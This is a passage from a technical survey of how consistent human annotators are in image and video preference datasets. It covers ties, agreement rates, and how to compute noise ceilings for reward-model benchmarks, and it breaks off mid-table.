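| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
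| Gave reasons too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

The 69 cases in the second row count as missed swaps, although the reasons participants gave fit their original choice. Some participants may have relied on memory and barely looked at the page. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant said the answer was not the one they had chosen, so someone who merely criticized the answer counted as having missed the swap. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

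In the 42 cases in the third row, people gave reasons for preferring an answer they had just rejected. These cases are the most troubling for anyone who relies on annotators' explanations, because they show that the reasons annotators give may not be why they chose as they did.

Wu goes further and argues that people construct preferences during the task instead of retrieving them from memory. Wu cites research in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced what they chose later, and other research in which simple changes in wording or display shifted annotators' preferences. This evidence suggests that preferences are malleable, but it doesn't establish how often they change when nobody interferes. Wu lists test-retest stability as a topic for future research.

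### Choosing a winner or giving a score

Annotators' consistency may also depend on whether they choose between outputs or rate each one separately. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same Chinese paintings both ways. Three groups of five specialists each judged 50 paintings of one type, such as landscapes. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on four aspects, including composition and color. After a two-day break, they compared the paintings in pairs, with ties allowed.

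| Measure of agreement | Choosing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rank correlations with the group's consensus | 0.777 to 0.923 | 0.714 to 0.870 |
| Average rank correlation between two experts (Spearman) | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Average rank correlation between two experts (Kendall) | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

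Choosing between paintings gave better agreement than rating them on every measure, though the difference in Kendall's correlation is tiny. But the experts always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. Each painting also appeared in about 24 pairs, so an expert's ranking from choices combined about 24 judgments of each painting on each aspect, while the ranking from ratings used only one.

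The last two rows of the table compare individual judgments and so avoid this problem. Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices by counting the higher-rated painting as the expert's choice and equal ratings as a tie. The remaining advantage of choosing over rating may be real, but the conversion could also produce it. If one expert rates two paintings 4 and 3 and another rates both 4, they count as disagreeing, although the second expert might have picked the same painting as the first if asked to choose.

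The comparisons took the experts about 108 hours, and the ratings took about 7. If we use the Spearman correlations in the table as r in the Spearman-Brown formula, five experts' choices have a reliability of 0.93 and their ratings 0.89. Ratings from nine experts per group would be about as reliable as the choices of five and take only about 13 hours. Zhao and colleagues could probably have used fewer comparisons, because a trial with a model's judgments gave nearly the same ranking with far fewer pairs. Even so, anyone who wants to rank a fixed set of pictures should consider hiring more raters before asking for more comparisons. A benchmark that compares each output with only one other doesn't get the benefit of 24 comparisons.

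Zhao and colleagues also repeated 30 pairs for each expert, with at least ten other pairs in between. The experts gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. This is higher than the 68.0% for AI answers, but the time between repeats could be much shorter than three days, and the paintings were chosen to range from poor to good.

The experts may also have looked more consistent because they preferred one side of the screen. Every expert chose the painting labeled A in more than half of the comparisons, with shares from 52.8% to 70.0%. The better painting may have come first more often, or the experts may have favored that position. Favoring it would have raised their measured consistency if the repeated pairs kept the same order. Reversing the order, as in the study of similar AI answers, prevents this.

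Researchers can also check consistency without repeating any comparisons, by looking for circular choices. An expert who prefers the first painting to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first has contradicted themselves. If experts chose at random and couldn't declare ties, about a quarter of all sets of three would be circular. For Zhao and colleagues' experts, the rate was 0.10% to 4.47%.

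Some outputs are hard to compare. In the study of community images, annotators first tried choosing between two images at a time. One image might portray a disabled adult as childlike while the other left out the disability, and annotators couldn't consistently decide which was worse. The researchers switched to ratings, but they could have added a tie option instead.

### What happens when annotators can call a tie

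Without a tie option, a guess and a firm preference produce the same label. Papadopoulos and colleagues had 30 people each choose between two generated images 60 times and report their confidence after each choice. On average, participants' confidence was high for 28 choices, medium for 22 and low for 10. The researchers had removed images with severe flaws, so participants often had to weigh subtle differences. Participants switched their gaze between the images more often when they were unsure, but the number of switches was a weak guide to confidence. It predicted whether confidence was high with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always answering "not high".

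*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) shows what happens to ties when annotators have to pick a winner. It compares images made with StruPO, a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, with those made with three rival methods. Fifteen annotators judged images for 2,000 prompts and could call a tie. The researchers then repeated the evaluation on the same pairs without the tie option. The third column of the table below counts half of the ties from the first evaluation as wins for StruPO.

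| Criterion and rival | StruPO wins / ties / losses | Wins if ties split evenly | Wins without a tie option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, Promptist | 54 / 22 / 24% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Beauty, VisualPrompter | 48 / 18 / 34% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Beauty, GPT-4o | 53 / 17 / 30% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| Match to prompt, Promptist | 36 / 37 / 27% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| Match to prompt, VisualPrompter | 39 / 32 / 29% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
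| Match to prompt, GPT-4o | 42 / 23 / 35% | 53.5% | 53.5% |

The last two columns never differ by more than 0.7 percentage points. Forcing people to choose produced a winner for every pair but added almost no information about which system they preferred.

Annotators might reliably prefer StruPO's image in half of the tied pairs and the rival's image in the other half. Or they might choose almost at random and give different answers next time. Repeating the forced choices would show which explanation is right. If the choices are almost random, a benchmark that includes such pairs scores reward models partly on whether they match guesses.

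Ties are most common when two systems are nearly equal. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The median share of ties was 11.4% across pairs of chatbots with enough votes, but 21.1% for pairs that were nearly equal. Dropping ties therefore makes the difference between nearly equal chatbots look clearer than it is.

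A tie option brings its own problems because people differ in how readily they use it. Individual experts in Zhao and colleagues' study called ties in between 0% and 25.7% of comparisons, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suspect that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Less certain experts might also call more ties and disagree more when they do choose. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who reported no preference whenever a difference was too small for them. This made the estimated differences between images more precise, but also too small.

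Annotators might also call a tie to save effort. *GenArena* (2026) found that a model used as a judge, when allowed to call a tie, did so in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner. Its accuracy on pairs with a clear winner was 54.9% with the tie option and 83.9% without it. A model's behavior is weak evidence about people, but a company could check its annotators for the same problem by including some pairs with an obvious winner.

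*TRIG* (2026), a study of how realistic generated textures look, includes a tie option on the grounds that it gives more faithful data when people can't tell images apart. That seems right for close pairs. Asking how strong a preference is would be even better, because annotators could then report a slight preference instead of having to choose between a win and a tie.

Researchers can also define ties afterwards if people have rated each image. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), models' pairwise accuracy rose when the researchers excluded pairs of images that a person had scored similarly. The researchers attribute much of the increase to random variation in the ratings. But small differences in taste could be real and harder to predict, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the excluded labels were noise.

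### From text to images

Slight preferences are probably less repeatable for images too. The text study that suggests this is small, but Pombo and colleagues' participants also rated similar photographs less consistently than varied ones. Johansson and colleagues discovered choice blindness with pictures of faces, but annotators may miss swaps at a different rate with generated images, especially if they can still see both images when they explain their choice.

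The 68.0% repeat agreement is harder to apply to images. Comparing two AI answers requires reading both and perhaps checking facts, and a tired annotator may skim. Comparing images takes less time. Papadopoulos and colleagues' participants took 11 seconds per choice on average and looked back at each image about three times. Forgetting one option while studying the other should therefore cause fewer errors with images than with text, although people can still overlook a small flaw.

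Private taste may also matter more for images than for text, because a text answer can be factually wrong in a way that most pictures can't. If so, image annotators could disagree with one another more than text annotators do, yet be more consistent with themselves. Video may be closer to text than to images in this respect, because annotators who watch two clips one after the other have to remember the first, and viewers' enjoyment can rise and fall within a single clip.

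## Agreement recorded in image and video preference data

Most pairs in the large image preference datasets have a label from only one person. Measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pairs, and developers usually arrange this only for a small sample or the test set. When people disagree, some developers keep the pair, while others drop it and calculate agreement on the rest, which raises the reported agreement.

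Three widely used datasets, ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPDv2), date from 2023. Better generators have long since replaced the ones that made their images, but developers still use the datasets as test sets. For example, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tests its reward model on all three.

### One label per pair

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues had annotators recruited through a data annotation company rank four to nine images made from the same prompt. Each ranking yields between six and 36 pairs, depending on the number of images. Only one annotator worked on each prompt, although inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back. The rankings produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

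Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 image pairs from another 40 prompts. Two annotators preferred the same image in 65.3% of pairs, which is a kappa of 0.31 if chance agreement is 50%. Two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. The paper gives margins of 5.6 points for the annotators and 11.1 for the researchers, so the difference between the two rates may not be real.

In the same sample, annotators matched their majority in only 53.9% of pairs, less often than they matched one another. This is hard to believe, because people should match the majority at least as often as they match one another, however opinion is split. Perhaps Xu and colleagues counted a tied vote as a mismatch. The researchers matched the annotators' majority in 73.4% of pairs, which is more plausible.

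Xu and colleagues filtered their test set by annotator rather than by pair, taking its 466 prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers. This removes careless annotators, but also careful ones whose taste differs from the researchers'. Agreement on the test labels may therefore be higher than 65.3%, but it can't be measured because each pair has only one label.

Pick-a-Pic's labels come from the people who wrote the prompts. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where users typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The site then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. In a pilot, raters agreed with each other more under this design than when they had to pick one of two or four images, though Kirstain and colleagues don't say how much more. The dataset has more than 500,000 choices.

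Kirstain and colleagues then asked "experts", who were their friends and colleagues, to predict the users' choices in the test set of 500 pairs. The experts scored 68.0%. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's answer and half a point if only the expert or only the user called a tie.

Under this rule, someone who picks a winner at random scores 50% on average, but the paper gives a random baseline of 56.8%. That is exactly what a person would score by calling every pair a tie if 68 of the 500 users' answers were ties:

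(68 × 1 + 432 × 0.5) / 500 = 56.8%

The experts' 68.0% is therefore only about 11 points higher than someone could get without looking, and it can't be compared directly with ImageReward's 65.3%.

The experts also knew less than the users about what each image was for. A user who types "lighthouse at dusk" may want a quiet picture for a bedroom wall, and an expert who sees only the prompt can't know that. Kirstain and colleagues stress this difference, but the experts' tastes must also have differed from the users', and the 68.0% combines both effects. The figure measures how well an outsider can guess what a user wanted, which matters to a company that wants to please its users, but it doesn't show whether those users would choose the same image again.

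### Easy and hard pairs in HPDv2

HPDv2 is the only one of the three with many labels for every pair in its test set. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, employed 50 labelers and seven people to check their work. One labeler ranked each group of four images in the training data, which gave 645,090 pairs. Ten labelers ranked each of the 400 groups of nine or ten images in the test data, which gave 15,300 pairs with ten labels each.

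The guidelines told labelers to rank an attractive image above a badly distorted or blurry one, even if the flawed image fitted the prompt better. If two images were about equally attractive, labelers were to rely more on the prompt. These rules probably raised agreement, because without them each labeler would have had to decide how to weigh beauty against fit to the prompt.

Two labelers agreed on 78.1% of test pairs, and a labeler agreed with the average ranking on 85.0%. The 85.0% figure is somewhat too high if the average included that labeler's own ranking. Wu and colleagues also report agreement for every pairing of image sources, including real photographs from COCO, a captioned image dataset.

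| Images compared | Agreement between two labelers |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% |
| COCO photographs and GLIDE | 90.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and DALL·E 2 | 66.0% |
| COCO photographs and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 65.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 65.2% |
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% |

GLIDE was much weaker than Stable Diffusion 2.0, so nearly everyone who compared their images preferred the same one. People agreed far less when the two generators were of similar quality, whether both were good or both were poor. Wine judges also look less reliable when the wines they taste together are similar.

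Five of the nine generators, including GLIDE, appear only in the test data. For the other four, which also supplied the training data, labelers agreed an average of 65.1% of the time across the six pairings. This is almost the same as ImageReward's 65.3%, and it is a better guide than 78.1% to how often a second labeler would have confirmed a training label. The 78.1% figure is higher because the test includes weak generators, not because the labelers were more careful.

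The labelers' qualifications don't explain it either. Wu and colleagues describe their labelers as average annotators without art training, yet list them as "Expert" in a table that compares datasets. Xu and colleagues also call their 137,000 pairs expert comparisons, although they hired their annotators through a company and trained them with written guidelines. Readers can learn little about who did the labeling from the word "expert" in these papers.

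### What "convergence" means in HPDv3

Ma and colleagues built Human Preference Dataset v3 (HPDv3) by adding high-quality photographs and images from newer generators. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. To qualify, they had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, drawn from 600 that 20 professional artists had judged. Someone guessing would pass 0.6% of the time. But someone who agrees with the accepted answer on 80% of pairs would fail 37% of the time, and someone who agrees on 70% would fail 76% of the time. The test therefore selects for sharing the artists' taste as well as for paying attention.

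Ma and colleagues report that average "convergence" is 76.5% in HPDv3 and 59.9% in HPDv2. They describe convergence as agreement among annotators who judged the same pair, but give no formula. Convergence can't be the rate at which two annotators agree. In HPDv2's test data, that rate is 78.1% overall and at least 61.6% for every pairing of image sources, so no average of these rates could be 59.9%. The figure can't come from the training data either, because only one labeler ranked each group of images.

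It is also unclear how much agreement a pair needed to be kept, because Ma and colleagues give the threshold as 90% in one passage and 95% in another. If at least 90% of annotators chose the same image in every kept pair, any two of them would agree at least 80% of the time. The 76.5% must therefore include pairs that Ma and colleagues later dropped, or come from a different formula.

In one worked example in the supplement, eight of nine people (88.9%) gave the same answer, and the pair received a "confidence score" of 0.98. In another, 94.7% gave the same answer, but the score was lower, at 0.95. The score is evidently not just the share of votes. It may give more weight to annotators with better test results, which the examples also list. In the second example, the fastest answer took less than a second, compared with an average of 11 seconds in the eye-tracking study by Papadopoulos and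 colleagues.

Even a clear definition wouldn't show that HPDv3's annotators were more consistent. HPDv3 includes good photographs and images from both recent generators and old ones such as GLIDE, and a wide range of quality raises agreement regardless of who judges.

Some of the pairs used to train Ma and colleagues' reward model have only one label each, so there was no vote among annotators. About 150,000 of these pairs come from Midjourney, an image generator whose users pick a favorite from four images, and another 250,000 come from HPDv2. Ma and colleagues trained a model on carefully selected pairs and used it to choose which HPDv2 pairs to keep. This resembles consensus filtering, with a model in place of additional annotators. It may remove careless labels, but it may also remove correct ones that differ from the model's predictions.

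### Keeping the pairs people agree on

In Multimodal RewardBench, the benchmark of text answers, narrower instructions raised "non-disagreement" on comparisons from 0.63 to 0.75. Yasunaga and colleagues also asked whether each answer was correct, and the share of unanimous verdicts on that question rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

The two figures of 0.75 measure different things. Annotators had three possible answers for each comparison, including a tie. If non-disagreement meant only that at least two of the three annotators gave the same answer, random answers would score at least 0.78, which is above the reported figure. The term more likely means that no annotator preferred the response another had rejected. Random answers would then score 0.56 if people used all three options equally often, so 0.75 is better than chance, but by less than it seems.

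More than half of the benchmark's 5,211 labels come from answer keys and other existing data instead of annotators' judgments. For questions requiring specialized knowledge or mathematics, Yasunaga and colleagues used answer keys to find responses with the right final answer, asked experts to check the reasoning, and dropped the responses in which the experts found flaws, about 40% of them.

A benchmark that used only the answer key would have labeled those flawed responses as good. Some of its labels would still have been right, because a response with bad reasoning and a right answer may be better than one with a wrong answer. But a reward model that penalized the bad reasoning and scored the other response higher would have lost a point.

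*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to generated images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making images from text, editing images, producing answers that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. In 57.4% of pairs, both outputs come from the same model, so they should often be hard to tell apart.

For all the tasks except reasoning, Hu and colleagues first removed pairs on which models almost always agreed. Nine models judged each pair twice, with the order of the outputs reversed the second time. They removed a pair if at least 90% of the 18 judgments (17 or more) were the same. People would probably have agreed on many of those pairs too, so removing them should have lowered human agreement.

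Three professional annotators then rated each of about 5,900 remaining pairs without knowing which model had made which output. Hu and colleagues say they used a seven-point scale, but the form they reproduce has six options, running from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". The scoring also fits a six-point scale better, because it counts 5 and above as a vote for A, 1 and 2 as a vote for B, and 3 and 4 as a tie. On a seven-point scale, those cutoffs would favor A.

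Hu and colleagues dropped a pair if its highest and lowest ratings were more than four points apart, if the average was between 3.0 and 4.0, or if most votes were ties. The table applies these rules to example ratings on a six-point scale.

| Three ratings | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | Kept, A wins |
| 5, 5, 3 | 4.33 | Kept, A wins |
| 6, 6, 2 | 4.67 | Kept, A wins |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.00 | Dropped, average too close to the middle |
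| 6, 6, 1 | 4.33 | Dropped, ratings too far apart |
| 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | Dropped, most votes are ties |

Hu and colleagues kept a pair with opposing votes only if the dissenter had a slight preference and at least one of the other two voters had a strong one. They kept 3,000 pairs, or about half, with 1,000 for each task. Because 1,000 is a round number, they probably also left out some pairs that passed, so fewer than half may have failed.

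Agreement on the pairs Hu and colleagues kept was 95.6%, excluding ties. It was 95.3% for image generation, 96.3% for editing and 95.2% for mixed answers. If this is the rate at which two annotators agree, and few votes were ties, about one pair in 15 has an opposing vote. Hu and colleagues compare models' accuracy with a human figure of more than 90%, but that figure applies only to pairs selected because people agreed on them. They don't report agreement for all 5,900 pairs.

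The annotators' votes weren't fully independent either. The company that supplied the annotators flagged disagreements, and reviewers examined them and corrected judgments when they thought it necessary. Hu and colleagues don't say how many judgments changed. Some corrections must have fixed oversights, but others may have overruled sincere minority preferences.

For the reasoning task, three annotators judged each response separately. A response could be preferred only if its answer was correct and all three found no major errors in its reasoning. Of the 1,000 rejected responses, 676 had a wrong final answer. The other 324 had a correct answer, but all three annotators found major errors in the reasoning. Hu and colleagues discarded responses when the annotators disagreed about the reasoning, so no disagreement was left to report.

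### Simpler questions about video

Developers of video reward models have tried to raise agreement by changing what they ask annotators rather than dropping pairs. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators either compared two videos or judged whether a single video passed or failed on a specific point, such as whether its movements were physically plausible.

| Task | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
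|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two videos | 54.67% | 0.35 | 30% |
| Passing or failing one video | 77.33% | 0.49 | 55% |

The last column gives chance agreement, calculated from the kappa formula. Chance agreement is at least 50% with two possible answers and at least 33% with three, so the annotators comparing videos, at 30%, must have had at least four, perhaps with separate answers for two good videos and two bad videos. Much of the 23-point gap in raw agreement comes from this difference in answer options. The gap in kappa is smaller because kappa corrects for chance agreement.

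The test was also small. Lian and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which differs slightly from Fleiss' kappa in small samples. The size of the difference implies that the annotators judged only about 75 single videos and 60 pairs.

Lian and colleagues nevertheless built their training data from passes and failures. They paired any video that passed with any that failed, even if the prompts differed, and labeled the first as better without asking anyone to compare the two. This avoids making people choose between nearly equal videos, but the labels don't show which of two passing videos people would prefer.

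Other video datasets show a similar contrast between types of question. VideoScore's annotators rated videos on scales with several levels and, according to Lian and colleagues, had a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1 in one trial. This is very low, perhaps partly because this measure counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement. VisionReward's annotators answered yes-or-no questions from a checklist and agreed about 89% of the time.

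That 89% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.78 if people answered "yes" half the time, but only 0.39 if they gave one of the two answers 90% of the time, as might happen with questions about rare faults.

A program can check some requirements without annotators. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, use one to check whether an image contains, for example, three red circles to the left of two blue squares. The program always gives the same image the same result, so its test-retest reliability is perfect. But it could still misclassify a blurred circle every time, and it doesn't measure which of two correct images people would like more.

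### Agreement without filtering

When researchers keep every pair, kappa is often between 0.3 and 0.4. It is 0.31 in ImageReward's sample, 0.30 for the four similar generators in HPDv2, 0.35 for Lian and colleagues' video comparisons, and 0.37 for the specialists who compared Chinese paintings. The raters ranged from contract workers to art specialists, so expertise alone evidently doesn't produce high agreement. The figures are similar partly by chance, though, because the studies gave raters different answer options and used different material.

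The table lists what each dataset's developers reported, with HPDv2's training figure estimated from its test data.

| Dataset | Who labeled | Labels per pair | What was dropped | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Contract annotators | 1 | Invalid annotations | 65.3% on a separate sample |
| Pick-a-Pic | User who wrote the prompt | 1 | Banned users, unsafe prompts | Others predicted the label with a score of 68.0% |
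| HPDv2, training | Contract annotators | 1 | No consensus rule | About 65%, estimated |
| HPDv2, test | Contract annotators | 10 | No consensus rule | 78.1% |
| HPDv3, annotated pairs | Annotators who passed a test | 9 to 19 | Pairs below 90% or 95% agreement | 76.5% "convergence", not defined |
| Multimodal RewardBench, comparisons | Paid experts | 3 | Three different answers, or a majority for a tie | 0.75 "non-disagreement" |
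| Multimodal RewardBench 2, image generation | Professional annotators | 3 | Pairs easy for models, wide disagreement, near ties | 95.3% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | Professional annotators | 3 | Same rules | 96.3% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, mixed answers | Professional annotators | 3 | Same rules | 95.2% |
| SoliReward, comparisons | Annotators | 5 | Nothing reported | 54.67%, kappa 0.35 |
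| SoliReward, pass or fail | Annotators | 5 per video | Nothing reported | 77.33%, kappa 0.49 |

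## Calculating the noise ceiling from agreement

Developers usually report how often two annotators agree, but someone comparing reward models needs the noise ceiling. The agreement rate sets limits on the ceiling but doesn't determine it exactly, because the same rate can occur when annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on others, or when they disagree moderately on every pair.

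### The range that agreement allows

For each pair, let m be the share of people who prefer the more popular item, which lies between 0.5 and 1. If the label comes from one person chosen at random, the best possible predictor always picks the more popular item and is right with probability m. Two people chosen at random agree if both prefer the more popular item or both prefer the other one. Averaging over all pairs gives the agreement A and the ceiling C:

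A = average of m² + (1 − m)²

C = average of m

They are easier to compare in terms of the more popular item's lead, d = 2m − 1, which is 0.4 for a 70–30 split:

A = (1 + average of d²) / 2

C = (1 + average of d) / 2

Because d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, so C is at least A. The square of an average is also never more than the average of the squares, so (2C − 1)² is at most 2A − 1. Together these give

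A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Since 2A − 1 is kappa for preference pairs, the upper limit is the square-root bound again, applied to choices instead of scores.

The ceiling equals the agreement rate A when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and reaches the upper limit when all pairs are equally contested. With 65% agreement, about the rate among ImageReward's annotators, the ceiling can be from 65% to 77.4%.

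Labels from a majority vote are easier to predict than labels from one person. The majority of three people prefers the more popular item with probability m³ + 3m²(1 − m), which equals 1/2 + (3d − d³)/4. This probability is a concave function of d², so the same two extremes give the lowest and highest ceilings. The table shows three sets of pairs that all have 65% agreement.

| How opinion divides | One label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
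|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of pairs unanimous, 70% evenly split | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| m spread evenly from 50% to 97% | 73.7% | 80.2% | 83.5% |
| Every pair split 77.4% to 22.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | 92.0% |

More votes don't help in the first row, because people are evenly split between the two items. In the last row, the label becomes more likely to match what most people prefer as votes are added.

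These ranges assume that annotators vote independently, that they come from the same population as the people who supplied the labels, and that the agreement rate is exact. ImageReward's agreement rate has a margin of 5.6 points, which widens the range for single labels to about 60% to 82%. The ceiling is an expected score, so a model can exceed it by chance. On 500 pairs with 65% agreement, a perfect predictor's score has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

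### Scoring higher than another person

A model can beat an individual human without passing the ceiling, because it can avoid that person's errors and unusual tastes.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this by simulation. Two annotators followed the same rule, which set the probability of a "yes" for each item. Each labeled half of 1,000 training items, and both labeled the same 100 test items. A simple model trained on their labels agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.16. The model's upper limit is √0.16 = 0.40. Because the annotators are identical, the same result would hold for one person labeling the test items twice, so a person's agreement with themselves isn't the ceiling either.

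In further simulations, models still beat the annotators' agreement under a broad range of conditions, including some where annotators used different thresholds. They fell below it when annotators relied heavily on information the models lacked. Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 real systems, in six papers, that scored higher than inter-annotator agreement.

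People easily confuse agreement with the noise ceiling, as research on image similarity shows. In one widely used dataset, people saw an image and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced the dataset, scores a model against all five votes on each test item, so picking the winner of a 4–1 vote earns 80%. The paper gives a person's expected score as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of votes for one version, which is 68% for the same vote.

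*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) reports both figures for six types of distortion. On average, two people agree 73.7% of the time, and always picking the winner of the vote scores 80.1%. Yet *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) gives 73.9% as the "human upper bound" on this dataset. A model that reached 73.9% would seem to have no room to improve, although a better one could score several points higher.

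### Leave-one-out baselines

A fairer human baseline is the leave-one-out score. When people choose between options, this score measures how well the majority vote of the others predicts each person's answer. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) used this method with groups of ten people who chose between the same pairs of sentences.

This baseline is conservative because a small group doesn't always prefer what most people prefer. The table gives the expected scores on a pair that divides people 70–30.

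| Who makes the prediction | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One other person | 58.0% |
| Majority of three others | 61.4% |
| Majority of nine others | 66.0% |
| Everyone in the population | 70.0% |

The majority of nine people picks the less popular item about one time in ten. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), a study of how people and neural networks recognize images, therefore treats its leave-one-out figure as a lower bound, since the true model should do at least as well. A reward model that beats the nine-person majority may have learned the group's shared taste more precisely than nine votes can show.

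Including each person's own vote in the majority gives the upper bound, which is 71.2% for the same pair with ten people. If the ten people flipped coins instead, it would still be 62.3%, although nobody can predict a coin flip. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) reports the same problem in recordings of brain activity from people who looked at pictures of streets. Brain activity from before a picture appeared couldn't contain any information about it, so both bounds should be zero for that period. The lower bound was 0.000, but the upper bound was 0.128. The study therefore compares its models with the lower bound.

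A published ceiling for generated images makes the same mistake of counting a person's own vote. For Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, two groups of five professional designers compared posters, logos and other designs from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. Zhu and colleagues report a ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it includes the designer's own vote. Five people flipping coins would score 68.8% by this formula. (The paper gives 62.5%, which is actually how often five coin flips split 3–2.)

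The reported votes are enough to calculate the real leave-one-out figure. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. After a 5–0 vote, every designer matches the rest. After a 4–1 vote, four of the five do. After a 3–2 vote, each of the three winners faces a 2–2 tie among the others, and each of the two losers faces a majority against them. Counting a tie as half a match gives

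0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 60.2%

This is 14 points below the published figure. Compared with this lower figure, a model with 61% accuracy looks about as good as a designer instead of much worse. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the model would be predicting the majority choice of five designers, which is easier than predicting one designer's choice.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) scores people and automatic evaluators against different targets. Three annotators checked whether each of 600 images matched its prompt. The annotators were each compared with the majority of the other two and reached a kappa of 0.656. The automatic evaluators were each compared with the majority of all three, and the two best reached 0.720 and 0.743. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that the evaluators can exceed the human figure because their target is less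 noisy. Their higher scores therefore don't show that they check images better than a person does.

### Estimating the ceiling from votes

Machine learning researchers call the gap between a perfect score and the ceiling C the Bayes error, so C is 1 minus the Bayes error. It is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. For two possible answers, it is the average across items of the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of one answer. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, showed that it can be estimated by averaging these smaller values directly, without training a model or seeing the images.

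The estimate is right on average if the shares are exact, but a handful of votes measures them only roughly. Three people voting on an evenly split pair will always produce a majority, so the pair looks less contested than it is. The table shows the average ceiling estimated this way.

| Votes per pair | True split 50–50 | True split 70–30 | True split 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
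| 5 | 68.8% | 74.6% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 71.2% | 90.0% |
| 50 | 55.6% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that the estimated ceiling is never too low on average, and that its bias shrinks quickly with more labels for clear cases but slowly for close ones, as in the table. For a set of easily recognized photographs with about 50 labels each, the bias is at most 0.3 percentage points. Preference pairs are a much worse case because they are often close and have few labels.

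Ishida and colleagues remove the bias by assuming that someone already knows which answer is truly more common for each item. Preference data rarely includes this information. Without it, one can use some of the votes to pick a winner and the rest to score it, which gives an estimate that is never too high on average. The ceiling therefore lies between this estimate and the one from counting all the votes, apart from sampling error.

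The 80.1% for image similarity is an estimate from five votes per item. Severo and colleagues correctly describe it as the best possible score on those particular votes, but no predictor could be expected to reach it. The 73.7% agreement is probably too high as well. Applied to five votes, p² + (1 − p)² gives the chance that two randomly drawn votes match, but it allows the same vote to be drawn twice, which happens a fifth of the time. Removing those cases lowers the agreement to 67.1% and the ceiling to at most 79.3%. Severo and colleagues also list a model at 81.4% for one type of distortion, where the maximum is 80.1%. If both figures refer to the same votes, at least one must be wrong.

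Five votes per pair can also narrow the range that agreement allows. The expected share of 5–0 votes is

(1 + 10 × average of d² + 5 × average of d⁴) / 16

The agreement rate gives the average of d², so this equation gives the average of d⁴, which indicates how unevenly disagreement is spread over the pairs. Hölder's inequality then shows that the average of d is at least (average of d²)^(3/2) / (average of d⁴)^(1/2). Given these two averages, the average of d is largest when some pairs are unanimous and the rest are equally contested. This method doesn't work with three votes per pair, because the expected share of 3–0 votes is (1 + 3 × average of d²)/4, which depends only on the agreement rate.

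Zhu and colleagues also report statistics for the four best generators in HPDv2's test set, using random groups of five of its ten labelers. Applying the calculation to both datasets gives the following ranges for predicting one person's label.

| Dataset | Agreement | Average share of votes for the winner | Ceiling from agreement alone | Ceiling from all five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
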